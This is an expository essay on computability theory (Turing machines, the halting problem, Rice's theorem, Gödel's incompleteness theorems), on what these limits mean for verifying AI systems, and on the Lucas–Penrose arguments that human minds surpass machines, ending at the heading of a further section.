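# Computability limits on machine intelligence and on verifying AI systems

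## What computability theory proves

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others developed it in the 1930s. Its best-known result is that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop when run on that input.

Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn two conclusions from computability theorems. One is that machines can never match the human mind, because the mind is not subject to limits that apply to every machine. The other is that nobody can prove an AI system safe, because safety depends on what a program does, and no general test exists for that. A rival view holds that the limits apply to people and machines alike and mainly affect verification, which means establishing that a system meets a stated property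 on every input or run in scope. Each position depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Proving that no method exists for solving a problem requires a definition of "method". *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) bases one on how people calculate. At any moment, a person calculating on squared paper sees only a limited number of symbols and is in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols and the state together determine the next small step, which may change a symbol, shift attention to a nearby square, or change the state. A long strip of squares would work as well as a two-dimensional sheet.

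A Turing machine is the same arrangement without the person. It has an unlimited tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule has the form "in this state, on reading this symbol, write that symbol, move one square left or right, and go into that state". An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two states. In the first state it prints 0, moves right and goes into the second, where it prints 1, moves right and goes back to the first. It prints 010101… forever. Modern definitions add a halting state, and a machine halts when it reaches that state.

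Turing also showed how to write any machine's table as a single number. He then designed a universal machine, which reads such a number from its tape and imitates the machine with that table. This meant programs could be treated as data. A program can take another program, or its own text, as input, much as a compiler can compile its own source code.

The Church–Turing thesis, in a common wording given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. "Effective" means roughly that a fixed set of rules settles each step and no insight is necessary. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because effective computation is an informal notion, and Turing admitted that the arguments for it were bound to be "appeals to intuition". But the evidence for it is good. Several definitions very different from Turing's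 pick out exactly the same functions, extra tapes or arbitrary choices add nothing to what the machines can compute, and no one has produced an intuitively acceptable method that a Turing machine cannot follow.

Turing was modelling a human clerk, so the Church-Turing thesis covers people who follow rules as much as it covers hardware. It doesn't settle whether human mathematicians do more than follow rules, and the arguments from Gödel against machine minds depend on the answer.

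### The halting problem

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if one program always stops with the right answer on every instance. The halting problem is the problem of telling, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. It is undecidable, and the proof takes a few lines. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set it out roughly like this:

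1. Suppose that a halting tester exists. Given any program p and input x, it always stops, with "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever.
2. Use the tester as a part of a new program, q. The input to q is the text of some program p, and q begins by running the tester on p with p's own text as the input.
3. If the tester outputs "yes", q goes into an endless loop. If it outputs "no", q stops at once. So q always does the opposite of what p does on its own text.
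4. Now run q on the text of q. If q halts, the tester must have output "no", which means that q does not halt. If q runs forever, the tester must have output "yes", which means that q does halt.

Both cases are contradictory. Building q took nothing exotic apart from the tester, so there is no such tester.

This argument does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing's machines print the digits of a number and ideally never stop, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Turing proved that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine prints infinitely many digits. He called machines that do "circle-free". His proof assumes that a tester for this exists and uses it to build a machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, picks out those that describe circle-free machines, and copies the first digit printed by the first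 such machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. When it reaches its own number, it has to find a digit by first finding that same digit, so it gets stuck. But if the tester were reliable, every stage would finish, so no such tester can exist. According to Hamkins and Nenu, Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referring argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem". Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, partly because he also proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to halting.

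Undecidable problems are not all equally hopeless. Take a program that looks for whole numbers x and y with x² + y² = 2, tries pairs in order of size and stops when it finds one. It soon arrives at x = y = 1 and stops, and anyone who watched the run now knows that it halts. Change the 2 to a 3 and the program runs forever. Watching will never establish this, because after a million failures the next pair might still succeed. (Reasoning establishes it easily. A whole number of size 2 or more has a square of at least 4, which is already too big, and the squares of 0 and 1 add up to at most 2.)

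A problem is semi-decidable if some program stops with "yes" on every instance whose answer is yes, and on every other instance either runs forever or stops without saying "yes". Halting is semi-decidable because a program can simulate the run and answer "yes" if it stops. Running forever is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate steps of the two procedures until one of them stopped. One always would, and that would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So although simulation eventually confirms any event that happens in a run, no general procedure can confirm every case in which the event never happens.

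### Reduction and Rice's theorem

Once mathematicians have proved one problem undecidable, they can prove others undecidable by reduction, which turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second would solve the first. Reducing the halting problem to a problem X shows that X is undecidable, but reducing X to the halting problem shows only that X is no harder than the halting problem, which is also true of many easy problems.

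Turing used a chain of reductions to prove that the problem in his title, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, has no solution. A solution would be a method for telling whether any given statement of first-order logic is provable. For each machine, he constructed a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether a machine ever prints 0, which he had already proved no method can do. Building on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no general method can tell whether an equation like those above, with whole-number coefficients and any number of unknowns, has a whole-number solution.

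For programs, one theorem does the work of endless separate reductions. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem is that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs. Both conditions need spelling out:

- The property must be semantic, meaning that it concerns what a program computes, whatever its code looks like. If two programs give the same results on the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, then either both have the property or neither does. "Outputs the square of its input" and "stops on every input" are semantic.
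- The property must be non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding the property, S. Suppose that some program decides S, and assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks S. (If it has S, the proof uses "not S" instead, since a program that decides one also decides the other.) Because S is non-trivial, some program b has it.

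For any program a and input i, one can write a new program t that, on any input n, first runs a on i and discards the result, then runs b on n and outputs whatever b outputs. If a halts on i, then t computes exactly what b computes, so t has S. If a runs forever on i, then t never gets past its first stage on any input, so it computes what the ever-running program computes and lacks S. A program that decided S could therefore determine whether a halts on i from the text of t, without anyone running t. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no program decides S.

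Suppose S is "outputs the square of its input". Then t runs another computation before squaring its input, so it squares numbers only if that computation halts. Papers that claim to prove that no general method can verify AI safety use the same construction, with a harmful action in place of the squaring.

The proof uses both conditions. Non-triviality guarantees that b exists. The semantic condition lets the proof carry the conclusion about b over to t, even though the two programs have different texts. This step fails for syntactic properties, which depend on a program's text, so the theorem does not hold for them. For example, reading a program is enough to decide whether it is under a thousand lines long or contains a loop instruction. The theorem also does not cover some properties of a program's runs. "Stops within a thousand steps on input 0" can be true of one squaring program and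 false of a slower one, so it is not semantic, and it can be decided by running the program for a thousand steps.

A syntactic property can still guarantee a semantic one. A program with no loops, backward jumps or recursion must stop on every input. Confirming that a program has none of these features therefore proves that it always stops, but this test also rejects many programs that would have stopped.

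### Gödel's theorems and their link to halting

Gödel's results came first, in 1931, and concern proof instead of calculation. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check whether any given line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and that statement's negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the two theorems in roughly these terms:

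- First theorem: in any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, there are statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.
- Second theorem: no such system can prove its own consistency.

Logicians call a system "incomplete" if it can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its language. Gödel proved the first theorem by constructing, for any such system F, an arithmetical sentence G that F proves equivalent to "G has no proof in F". If F proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof in F, which is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. To show that F cannot disprove G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser constructed a modified sentence for which consistency is enough.

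The halting problem gives a shorter argument for a result like this. Suppose a formal system proved only truths and settled every statement of the form "program a halts on input i". A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found either a proof that a halts on i or a proof that it does not. This search would always succeed, so the halting problem would be decidable. Since it is undecidable, every formal system that proves only truths must leave some of these statements unsettled. If the system has enough arithmetic to follow a computation, the unsettled statements are always about runs that never end, because the steps of a run that does end can be written out as a proof that it halts.

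The second theorem gives a specific program of this kind. The program searches through the proofs of F for a proof that 0 = 1 and stops if it finds one. If F is consistent, the program runs forever, but F cannot prove that it does, because that would amount to proving F consistent.

A statement that is unprovable in one formal system can always be proved in another, if only one that adopts it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the idea that some truths are beyond all proof a common misunderstanding. This is correct, but adopting a statement as an axiom gives nobody a reason to believe it. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for ordinary mathematics, and proving an arithmetical truth that they cannot prove would require methods that go beyond them. Gödel's theorems also do not apply to some useful theories. The theory of whole numbers with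 addition but no multiplication is decidable, and Alfred Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers with both operations is too.

### One method for all programs

Most misuse of these theorems comes from swapping two quantifiers, the logician's name for "for every" and "there is". Compare two claims:

- There is no tester that gives the right answer for every program.
- There is a program for which no tester gives the right answer.

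The halting theorem establishes that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. For any one program and input, however, some program does give the correct answer. That answer is either "halts" or "does not halt", so either a one-line program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. Christopher Strachey's 1965 version of the theorem, reproduced on egdaylight's computing blog, includes the crucial qualification that no program can examine any other program and tell "in every case" whether it will terminate.

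For many individual programs, it is easy to prove whether they stop. Anyone who reads a program that prints one line and stops can prove that it stops, and it is also easy to prove that a search for whole-number solutions to x² + y² = 3 never stops. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not settle whether a particular AI system or aircraft controller can be verified. People may fail to find a proof for a given program, and by Gödel's theorem any one formal system will leave some programs undecided.

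For each candidate tester, the self-referring proof builds a program that contains a copy of the tester and on which the tester fails. A different tester may handle that program correctly. Adding a special case can fix the first tester on that program, but this creates a new tester, which fails on a new program. Every tester fails on infinitely many inputs, because if it failed on only finitely many, a finite list of corrections would repair it. Undecidability is therefore a kind of worst-case hardness. It guarantees that some instances are hard, but it does not establish which ones matter in practice or how common they are among the programs people write.

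The proof that halting is undecidable concerns the set of all programs, which includes programs with unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input after it starts has only finitely many configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such programs, and every physical computer has finite memory. But checking every configuration can be impractical, since a machine with only a million two-state parts has 2 to the power 1,000,000 of them, a number some 300,000 digits long. This is a problem of size rather than undecidability, and it calls for different remedies.

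### Sound, complete and always terminating

Rice's theorem bears on verification most directly through a conflict among three requirements for a verifier, a program that reads systems and passes some of them. The first two depend on a specification, which states exactly what property a system is supposed to have. A sound verifier never passes a system that lacks the property, and a complete verifier passes every system that has it. (This sense of "complete" is related to the logician's but differs from it.) The third requirement is that the verifier always stop with a verdict, whatever system it is given.

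For a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs, no verifier can be all three. One that was would pass exactly the programs with the property, and would always stop, so it would decide the property, against Rice's theorem. Giving up any one of the three changes the picture:

- Sound and terminating, but not complete. The verifier may stop without passing a good program. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, build their approach to the halting problem on this bargain. They require every answer to be correct, but allow the tool to return "unknown".
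- Complete and terminating, but not sound. A tool that runs a program on a thousand test inputs, with a time limit on each, and rejects it only if one of them gives a wrong output will never turn away a good program. It will pass some bad ones.
- Sound and complete, but not always terminating. To verify "halts on input 0", run the program on 0 and pass it when it stops. On the others the verifier runs forever.

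The first two are always possible, since a verifier that passes nothing is sound and one that passes everything is complete, but both of these verifiers are worthless. The value of a sound verifier therefore depends on how many good programs it passes. A warning about a system that has the property is a false alarm, and too many false alarms make the tool useless.

A verifier that may run forever can accept every program with a given property, and no others, only if the property is semi-decidable. Many properties are not. An extension of Rice's theorem, due to Rice and Norman Shapiro, shows that if a semantic property is semi-decidable, any program that has it does so because of its results on finitely many inputs, and no further results can take the property away. "Never outputs a forbidden command, on any input" is therefore not semi-decidable, because a program that behaves well on any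 finite number of inputs may still behave badly on the next. No verifier for such a property can be both sound and complete, even with unlimited time. However, a search can eventually find every program that breaks the rule without ever flagging one that keeps it. Most of what people want from a safe system has this "never, on any input" form.

### Deciding a property and checking a proof

The results so far concern a verifier that receives only a program. The verifier's task is different if the program comes with a proof, because checking a proof is decidable. By the definition of a formal system, a program called a proof checker can determine whether a given sequence of lines proves a given statement by mechanically checking each line against the axioms and rules. The checker always halts, even in systems where no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof.

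In the earlier example of a program that searches for solutions to x² + y² = 3, a tool given only the code has to find the argument that numbers of size 2 or more are too large. A proof checker given the code and a formal version of that argument only has to confirm a few lines of arithmetic. Logicians and engineers call such supporting evidence a certificate when a simple program can check it. A person, a search program or an AI system must still find the certificate, with no guarantee of success. But the finder need not be trustworthy, because a correct checker rejects wrong proofs.

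The same contrast between finding and checking reappears among decidable problems, where the issue is cost. Complexity theory sorts these problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input, and counts growth as manageable when it is polynomial, that is, bounded by some fixed power of the length. Four classes matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
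- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.
- **coNP** contains the problems in which every "no" answer has such a certificate.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both lie inside PSPACE. A problem is "hard" for one of these classes if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. The standard NP example is deciding whether some setting of a circuit's on-off inputs makes its output 1. Such a setting is a certificate, and checking it takes one run of the circuit. Deciding whether the output is 0 for every setting is a coNP problem, and verification problems usually have this form. One counterexample refutes the claim that the output is always 0, but the obvious way to confirm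 the claim is to try every setting. For a circuit with 300 inputs, that means more runs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

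## Arguments from Gödel and Turing that machines cannot match human minds

Many people who have followed the proof of Gödel's first theorem have come away convinced that they can see a truth no machine could reach. Written out, their argument runs:

1. The statements of arithmetic that a machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If this system is consistent and has enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove, known as its Gödel sentence. The machine therefore cannot produce that sentence.
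3. A human being can see that the sentence is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the human mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works for any machine, so the human mind is not a machine at all.

The argument is almost as old as Gödel's theorem. In 1941 the logician Emil Post wrote that once someone has built a logic machine, people can prove a theorem that it does not prove. He then reconsidered and concluded only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they do. Stanisław Krajewski tells this history in *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), an issue of the journal Studia Semiotyczne about the argument. Most mathematical logicians now reject the argument, he reports, though not all for the same reason.

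### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the best-known version of the argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas 1961). He began by arguing that a machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so one could write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. A full record of the machine's work would then be a formal proof. Lucas allowed the machine to make random choices, as long as it chose only among permitted steps.

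The premise that a machine corresponds to a formal system applies even to a neural network, which is nothing like a list of axioms, because the network runs on a computer. Chalmers (1995) notes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that for any program that accepts certain statements, there is a formal system that proves those statements and their logical consequences, though its axioms and rules may be extremely complicated. Because the system also proves the consequences, a program that accepts even one contradiction corresponds to a system that proves every statement, and Gödel's theorem does not cover such systems.

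An obvious reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine. Lucas answered that this makes a new machine, which has a new Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to add its own Gödel sentences, one after another, doesn't help either, because the machine with that routine is still a machine and so has a Gödel sentence.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, must first name a definite machine. Lucas then points to a sentence that he can produce but the machine cannot. If the mechanist changes the machine, Lucas finds another such sentence for the new one.

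Lucas's argument, even if it worked, would refute only the thesis that some program has exactly the abilities of a human mind. It would give no reason to think that an AI system could not do a mathematician's job. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and that someone could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour. He called the question that the machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He also allowed that a complicated enough artefact might have a mind, though he would then have stopped calling it a machine.

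### Turing's answers to the "Mathematical Objection"

Turing had already discussed the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered a "Mathematical Objection", which starts from the fact that for any machine playing the game, there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, and claims that humans have no such limitation. In his example, the interrogator describes a second machine, related in a certain way to the one being questioned, and asks whether this second machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything.

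Turing's short answer was that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that human minds are free of the limits that apply to machines. He thought the objection deserved a fuller reply, because catching a machine out does give a person a genuine feeling of superiority. But people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine does. They have also beaten only that one machine. Other machines may answer the same question correctly, and no one can beat all of them at once.

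Lucas had a good reply to Turing's point that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone them all. Mechanists claim that some single machine is equivalent to the mind, so Lucas needs only to outdo whichever machine they name to refute them. Turing's point does succeed against the different claim that people are cleverer than machines in general.

Turing had already made the point about mistakes in a 1947 lecture on the computer he was designing. He considered a machine built to tell provable formulas from unprovable ones. Such a machine must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, and people excuse these blunders and give them another chance. A machine could likewise always answer if it were allowed occasional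 errors. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said. He added that several theorems come close to proving exactly that, but that they have no bearing on how much intelligence a machine may display if it does not claim to be infallible.

In a report the next year he gave the example of the young Gauss, who was told to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 and is supposed to have written down 483 at once, using a shortcut for series with equal steps. If the teacher then set a series that looked regular but had 112 where 111 should be, Gauss might apply the shortcut and get it wrong, while a slower child who added the numbers one by one would not. In a radio talk of about 1951 Turing called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to find new methods.

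This puts the mathematician in the same position as the verifiers described earlier, which cannot be sound, complete and always terminating all at once. People who try to settle hard questions sometimes err and sometimes get no answer. Turing compared a machine that keeps running without producing a result to the mathematicians who had by then worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years.

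Defenders of the argument can reply that such slips are irrelevant. Lucas held that human inconsistencies are like the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and that people drop a contradiction once they notice it. Chalmers, who rejects the argument, also has some sympathy with the idea that people's underlying competence is sound. He finds it implausible that people could see the truth of Gödel sentences only because their reasoning is unsound. So it is worth asking whether the argument works if human mathematical reasoning is consistent apart from slips.

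### Knowing that the system is consistent

The argument fails at its third premise. Gödel's proof establishes only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove this conditional statement too, and so can the system itself. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, because the axioms look plainly true of the counting numbers. But nobody has any such insight into a system that matches the entire output of a human mind.

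The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection before Lucas published. Ernest Nagel and James Newman had suggested in a popular account of Gödel's proof that the mind has powers beyond those of existing machines, and in 1960 Putnam called this a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". According to Studia Semiotyczne, Nagel and Newman replied that Putnam had dogmatically assumed that a machine could find any consistency proof that a person could find. That was a fair criticism, since nobody has proved this either, but Putnam did not need to prove it. Their conclusion follows from Gödel's theorem only if people can recognise consistency where the machine cannot.

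Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how demanding it can be to judge whether a formal system is consistent. Adding the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was true, and following Gödel's argument would never have settled the question.

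Lucas's game requires him to recognise whether any system a mechanist might name is consistent. A search for a contradiction runs forever exactly when the system is consistent, so someone who could always recognise consistent systems could tell which of these searches never stop. No program can do this. Koellner therefore argues that Lucas cannot assume a person has this ability, because that would assume his conclusion.

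Krajewski states the same difficulty as a dilemma. If Lucas asserts the Gödel sentence of every machine he is offered, he will sometimes assert a falsehood, because an inconsistent machine's Gödel sentence is false. If he asserts it only for the consistent machines, he assumes that he can identify them, which is what he set out to prove.

Lucas knew that consistency was the weak point and defended it in several ways:

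- **People are not inconsistent machines.** Putnam had suggested to him that they might be. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves every statement whatever, while people are selective about what they assert. But a system proves everything only if it goes on drawing every consequence by the standard rules. A contradiction that nobody has noticed can sit harmlessly in a mind or a machine for a long time. Lucas himself mentions the naive theory of sets, which seemed like common sense and turned out to be inconsistent.
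- **A mind can assert its own consistency.** Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent machine from proving its own consistency, but Lucas held that a mind "which is not a machine" faces no such bar and may use informal arguments. This assumes what he was trying to prove.
- **Thought would be impossible otherwise.** Lucas argued that people must assume they are consistent if they are to think at all. Perhaps so, but having to assume something is not the same as knowing it.
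- **Proofs can come from outside the system.** In later papers Lucas pointed to Gerhard Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent, which uses methods from outside arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes the trouble with this. Those outside methods need to be consistent as well, and it is not clear that people can step outside their own minds to check them.

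The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a related problem in 1967. Constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires knowing exactly what the system is, and a program equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. He also stressed that his argument was a scheme for refuting any specific machine that a mechanist puts forward. Such help could be enough to write the sentence down, which is routine once the program is available, but it would not show that the program's system is consistent. As for the second reply, a mechanist can believe that some program matches the human mind without being able to say which.

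### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and turned it on Lucas with this sentence:

> Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he contradicts himself, because he is asserting that he cannot consistently do what he is doing. So he cannot consistently assert it, and since this is all the sentence claims, it is true. Anyone else can assert it consistently. Whiteley can therefore state a truth that Lucas cannot, just as Lucas can supposedly state a truth that the machine cannot.

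The original argument also implies that Whiteley's mind is not the same as Lucas's. That is correct, but nobody would conclude that Whiteley has a different kind of mind, with powers Lucas's lacks. Lucas could make up a sentence about Whiteley in return. If someone cannot assert a sentence about themselves that others can assert, that is not a sign that they are a machine.

A Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about whole numbers, whereas Whiteley's sentence uses loose notions of assertion and consistency and resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Lucas's supporters can fairly say that nobody should conclude much from it. However, an exact version of the same difficulty came up thirty years later, in the debate over Roger Penrose's argument.

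### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He rejected the suggestion that mathematicians follow a program too complicated for them to survey. He argued that they must be able to reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious, rather than rely on obscure rules that they could never understand.

*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) presents a more careful argument. Penrose first argued that human mathematicians are not using a procedure that they could know to be sound, where "sound" means that it yields only truths. Chalmers and Koellner both accept this. But mathematicians might still be using a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, and Penrose tried to rule this out. He argued that if a formal system F captures human reasoning, people must find its axioms true, and they could hardly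 be relying on rules that they regard as dubious. He concluded that they could check F piece by piece and see that it is sound.

Chalmers replied that a simulation of an entire brain would not divide neatly into axioms and rules. The equivalent formal system might have "rules" as complicated as the brain, and no one could tell by inspection whether they were valid. The same reply applies to the earlier book, because a mathematician can find each step of a published proof obvious even if the brain process that makes it obvious is far too complicated to survey.

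Late in *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gives a second argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. Chalmers, who thinks that most commentators missed it, restates it roughly like this:

1. Suppose I know that my mathematical reasoning is captured by F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is also sound.
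3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I have used nothing except F and the assumption that I am F, so my present reasoning is captured by F′.
6. This is a contradiction, so I cannot know of any F that it captures my reasoning.

The conclusion is weaker than "I am not a machine", but if the argument worked, people could not find out which program they were running, even from a complete study of the brain.

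Chalmers found the flaw in the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this leads to a contradiction even when nobody assumes that the reasoner is a machine. Imagine a reasoner who can do arithmetic, who knows that they believe whatever they can prove and whatever follows from their beliefs, and who is completely certain that these beliefs contain no contradiction. Gödel's technique supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can then argue:

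1. Suppose I believed G. I would then believe that I believe it. But G is equivalent to "I do not believe G", so I would also believe that I don't. My beliefs would contradict one another.
2. My beliefs do not contradict one another. So I do not believe G.
3. But this is equivalent to G, so I have just proved G, and I believe it.
4. By the first step, my beliefs contradict one another.

The reasoner's certainty about their own consistency has made them inconsistent. It is more natural to give up this certainty than the other assumptions, which are modest and which Penrose's argument also uses. People may well be consistent, and may have decent grounds for thinking so, but they can't be certain of it in the way Penrose's argument requires.

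This limit applies to humans as well as machines, at least to the extent that humans resemble this idealized reasoner, though real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Whiteley's sentence expresses the same idea in loose English rather than arithmetic.

Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found a related problem. Penrose's reasoning seems to need a notion of truth that applies without restriction, even to sentences about truth. This notion produces the liar paradox and makes the argument's premises inconsistent.

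Penrose had larger aims than refuting mechanism. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the logician Feferman writes that the book advances "deep convictions and daring conjectures about the nature of human thought and consciousness". In the first part of the book, Penrose rejects every computational account of mathematical thought. In the second, he argues that explaining consciousness will take an undiscovered, non-computational extension of quantum physics. He suggested that the relevant processes take place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

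Even physics of that kind might not explain the mind. In his commentary on Turing, Jack Copeland points out that the argument, if sound, would rule out far more than ordinary computers. Turing also defined "oracle machines", which can consult a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. But there are questions that each oracle machine cannot answer, so the argument from Gödel would show that the mind is not one of these machines either. Copeland doubts that any scientific account of the mind would survive the argument. Penrose accepted that his argument applies this widely and said he would not blame readers for losing faith in it at that point. He still believed it, and concluded that the mind is "something very mysterious".

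### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. In a 1951 lecture he drew a weaker conclusion, which he called a mathematically established fact. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions of equations, or both. An absolutely unsolvable problem is one that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle.

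Suppose that some program produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that an idealised human mind can prove, and that such a mind proves only truths. The program then corresponds to a consistent formal system, so there is a true sentence that it cannot prove. It cannot prove the sentence's negation either, because the negation is false. Since the mind can prove only what the program can, the mind can neither prove nor disprove the sentence. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are absolutely unsolvable problems.

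Gödel thought that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. He hoped that someone would prove the first claim once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about truth. He also saw the gap in arguments like Lucas's. His theorems don't rule out that the mind is equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning and mistakes this inability for boundlessness.

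Koellner set out to test all this rigorously. He wrote down axioms for arithmetic, for truth and for what an idealised mind can prove, and he made the mind extremely powerful so as to be generous to Lucas and Penrose. It knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, never errs, and knows what it knows. From these axioms one can prove Gödel's either–or conclusion. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson then show what happens when one adds various forms of mechanism:

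- "Some program has the same mathematical output as the mind" is consistent with the axioms.
- "The mind knows that some program has the same output as it does" is also consistent with them.
- "There is a particular program that the mind knows to have the same output as it does" contradicts them.

So an idealised mind could be a machine, and could even know that it is one, but it could not know which one. Inferring "I am not a program" from "I cannot know which program I am" again swaps quantifiers. Koellner suspects that the subtle difference between these claims led people to think they had a proof. His axioms seem to cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. If they do, those assumptions cannot prove that minds are not machines, and defenders of the argument will need new ones.

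### Recent defences, and what evidence would look like

The argument still has defenders. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, looked back on his paper and explained why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He wrote that Gödel's theorem "gave me something more". He still saw the argument as a method for disproving any particular machine model of the mind. Penrose defended his second argument again in a 2006 lecture, published in 2011.

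The philosopher Storrs McCall offered another version of the argument in 1999. According to his abstract in *Godelian arguments*, part of the bibliography by Chalmers and Bourget, Haim Gaifman replied that McCall's version rested on a technical oversight and that a simpler, more forceful version fails too. Gaifman did accept a weaker conclusion, that if a computer simulates all human mathematical reasoning, people cannot fully grasp how it works, even in principle. This resembles Benacerraf's and Koellner's conclusions, and it is probably the most that anyone can conclude about the human mind from Gödel's theorem.

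None of this proves that the mind is a machine. Logic alone does not settle whether a program could in principle reproduce all of human thought. The answer also depends on evidence, so it helps to ask what would count as evidence that no program could.

A list of correct answers would not prove that human minds can do something no machine can. A person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and for any finite list of answers, there is a program that stores those answers. The debate is therefore about idealised minds that never tire or die. Unpredictable behaviour would not prove that minds surpass machines either, because a machine with a source of random numbers can behave unpredictably without being any better at mathematics.

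It would be more impressive if a person could tell which programs run forever without giving a proof, and kept being right as the programs grew longer and every known method failed. Even this would be hard to check, because only a proof can confirm that a program runs forever, and a machine that lists all the proofs of the relevant formal system would eventually find the same proof. The best evidence would be a long record of such verdicts, with no program stopping unexpectedly and later proofs continuing to confirm them. Most people would take that record as a sign of something strange, but an undiscovered program could still have produced it.

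Evidence might also come from physics, if someone found a process in the brain that no computer could simulate and showed that mathematical thought depends on it. Penrose has proposed such a process, but his proposal relies on a theory that does not exist yet.

In practice, mathematicians have relied on proof. Fermat's last theorem amounts to the claim that a certain simple search never ends. Nobody could just see that this was true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. People occasionally adopt new axioms, but so far only finitely many, and a program could use those too. A program that listed every proof from the axioms mathematicians now accept would eventually reach every theorem they have proved from them. It would be very slow, and mathematicians are far better at finding the proofs worth having. But Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that machines cannot match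 their speed and judgement.

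## Arguments that human-level intelligence cannot be learned or modelled

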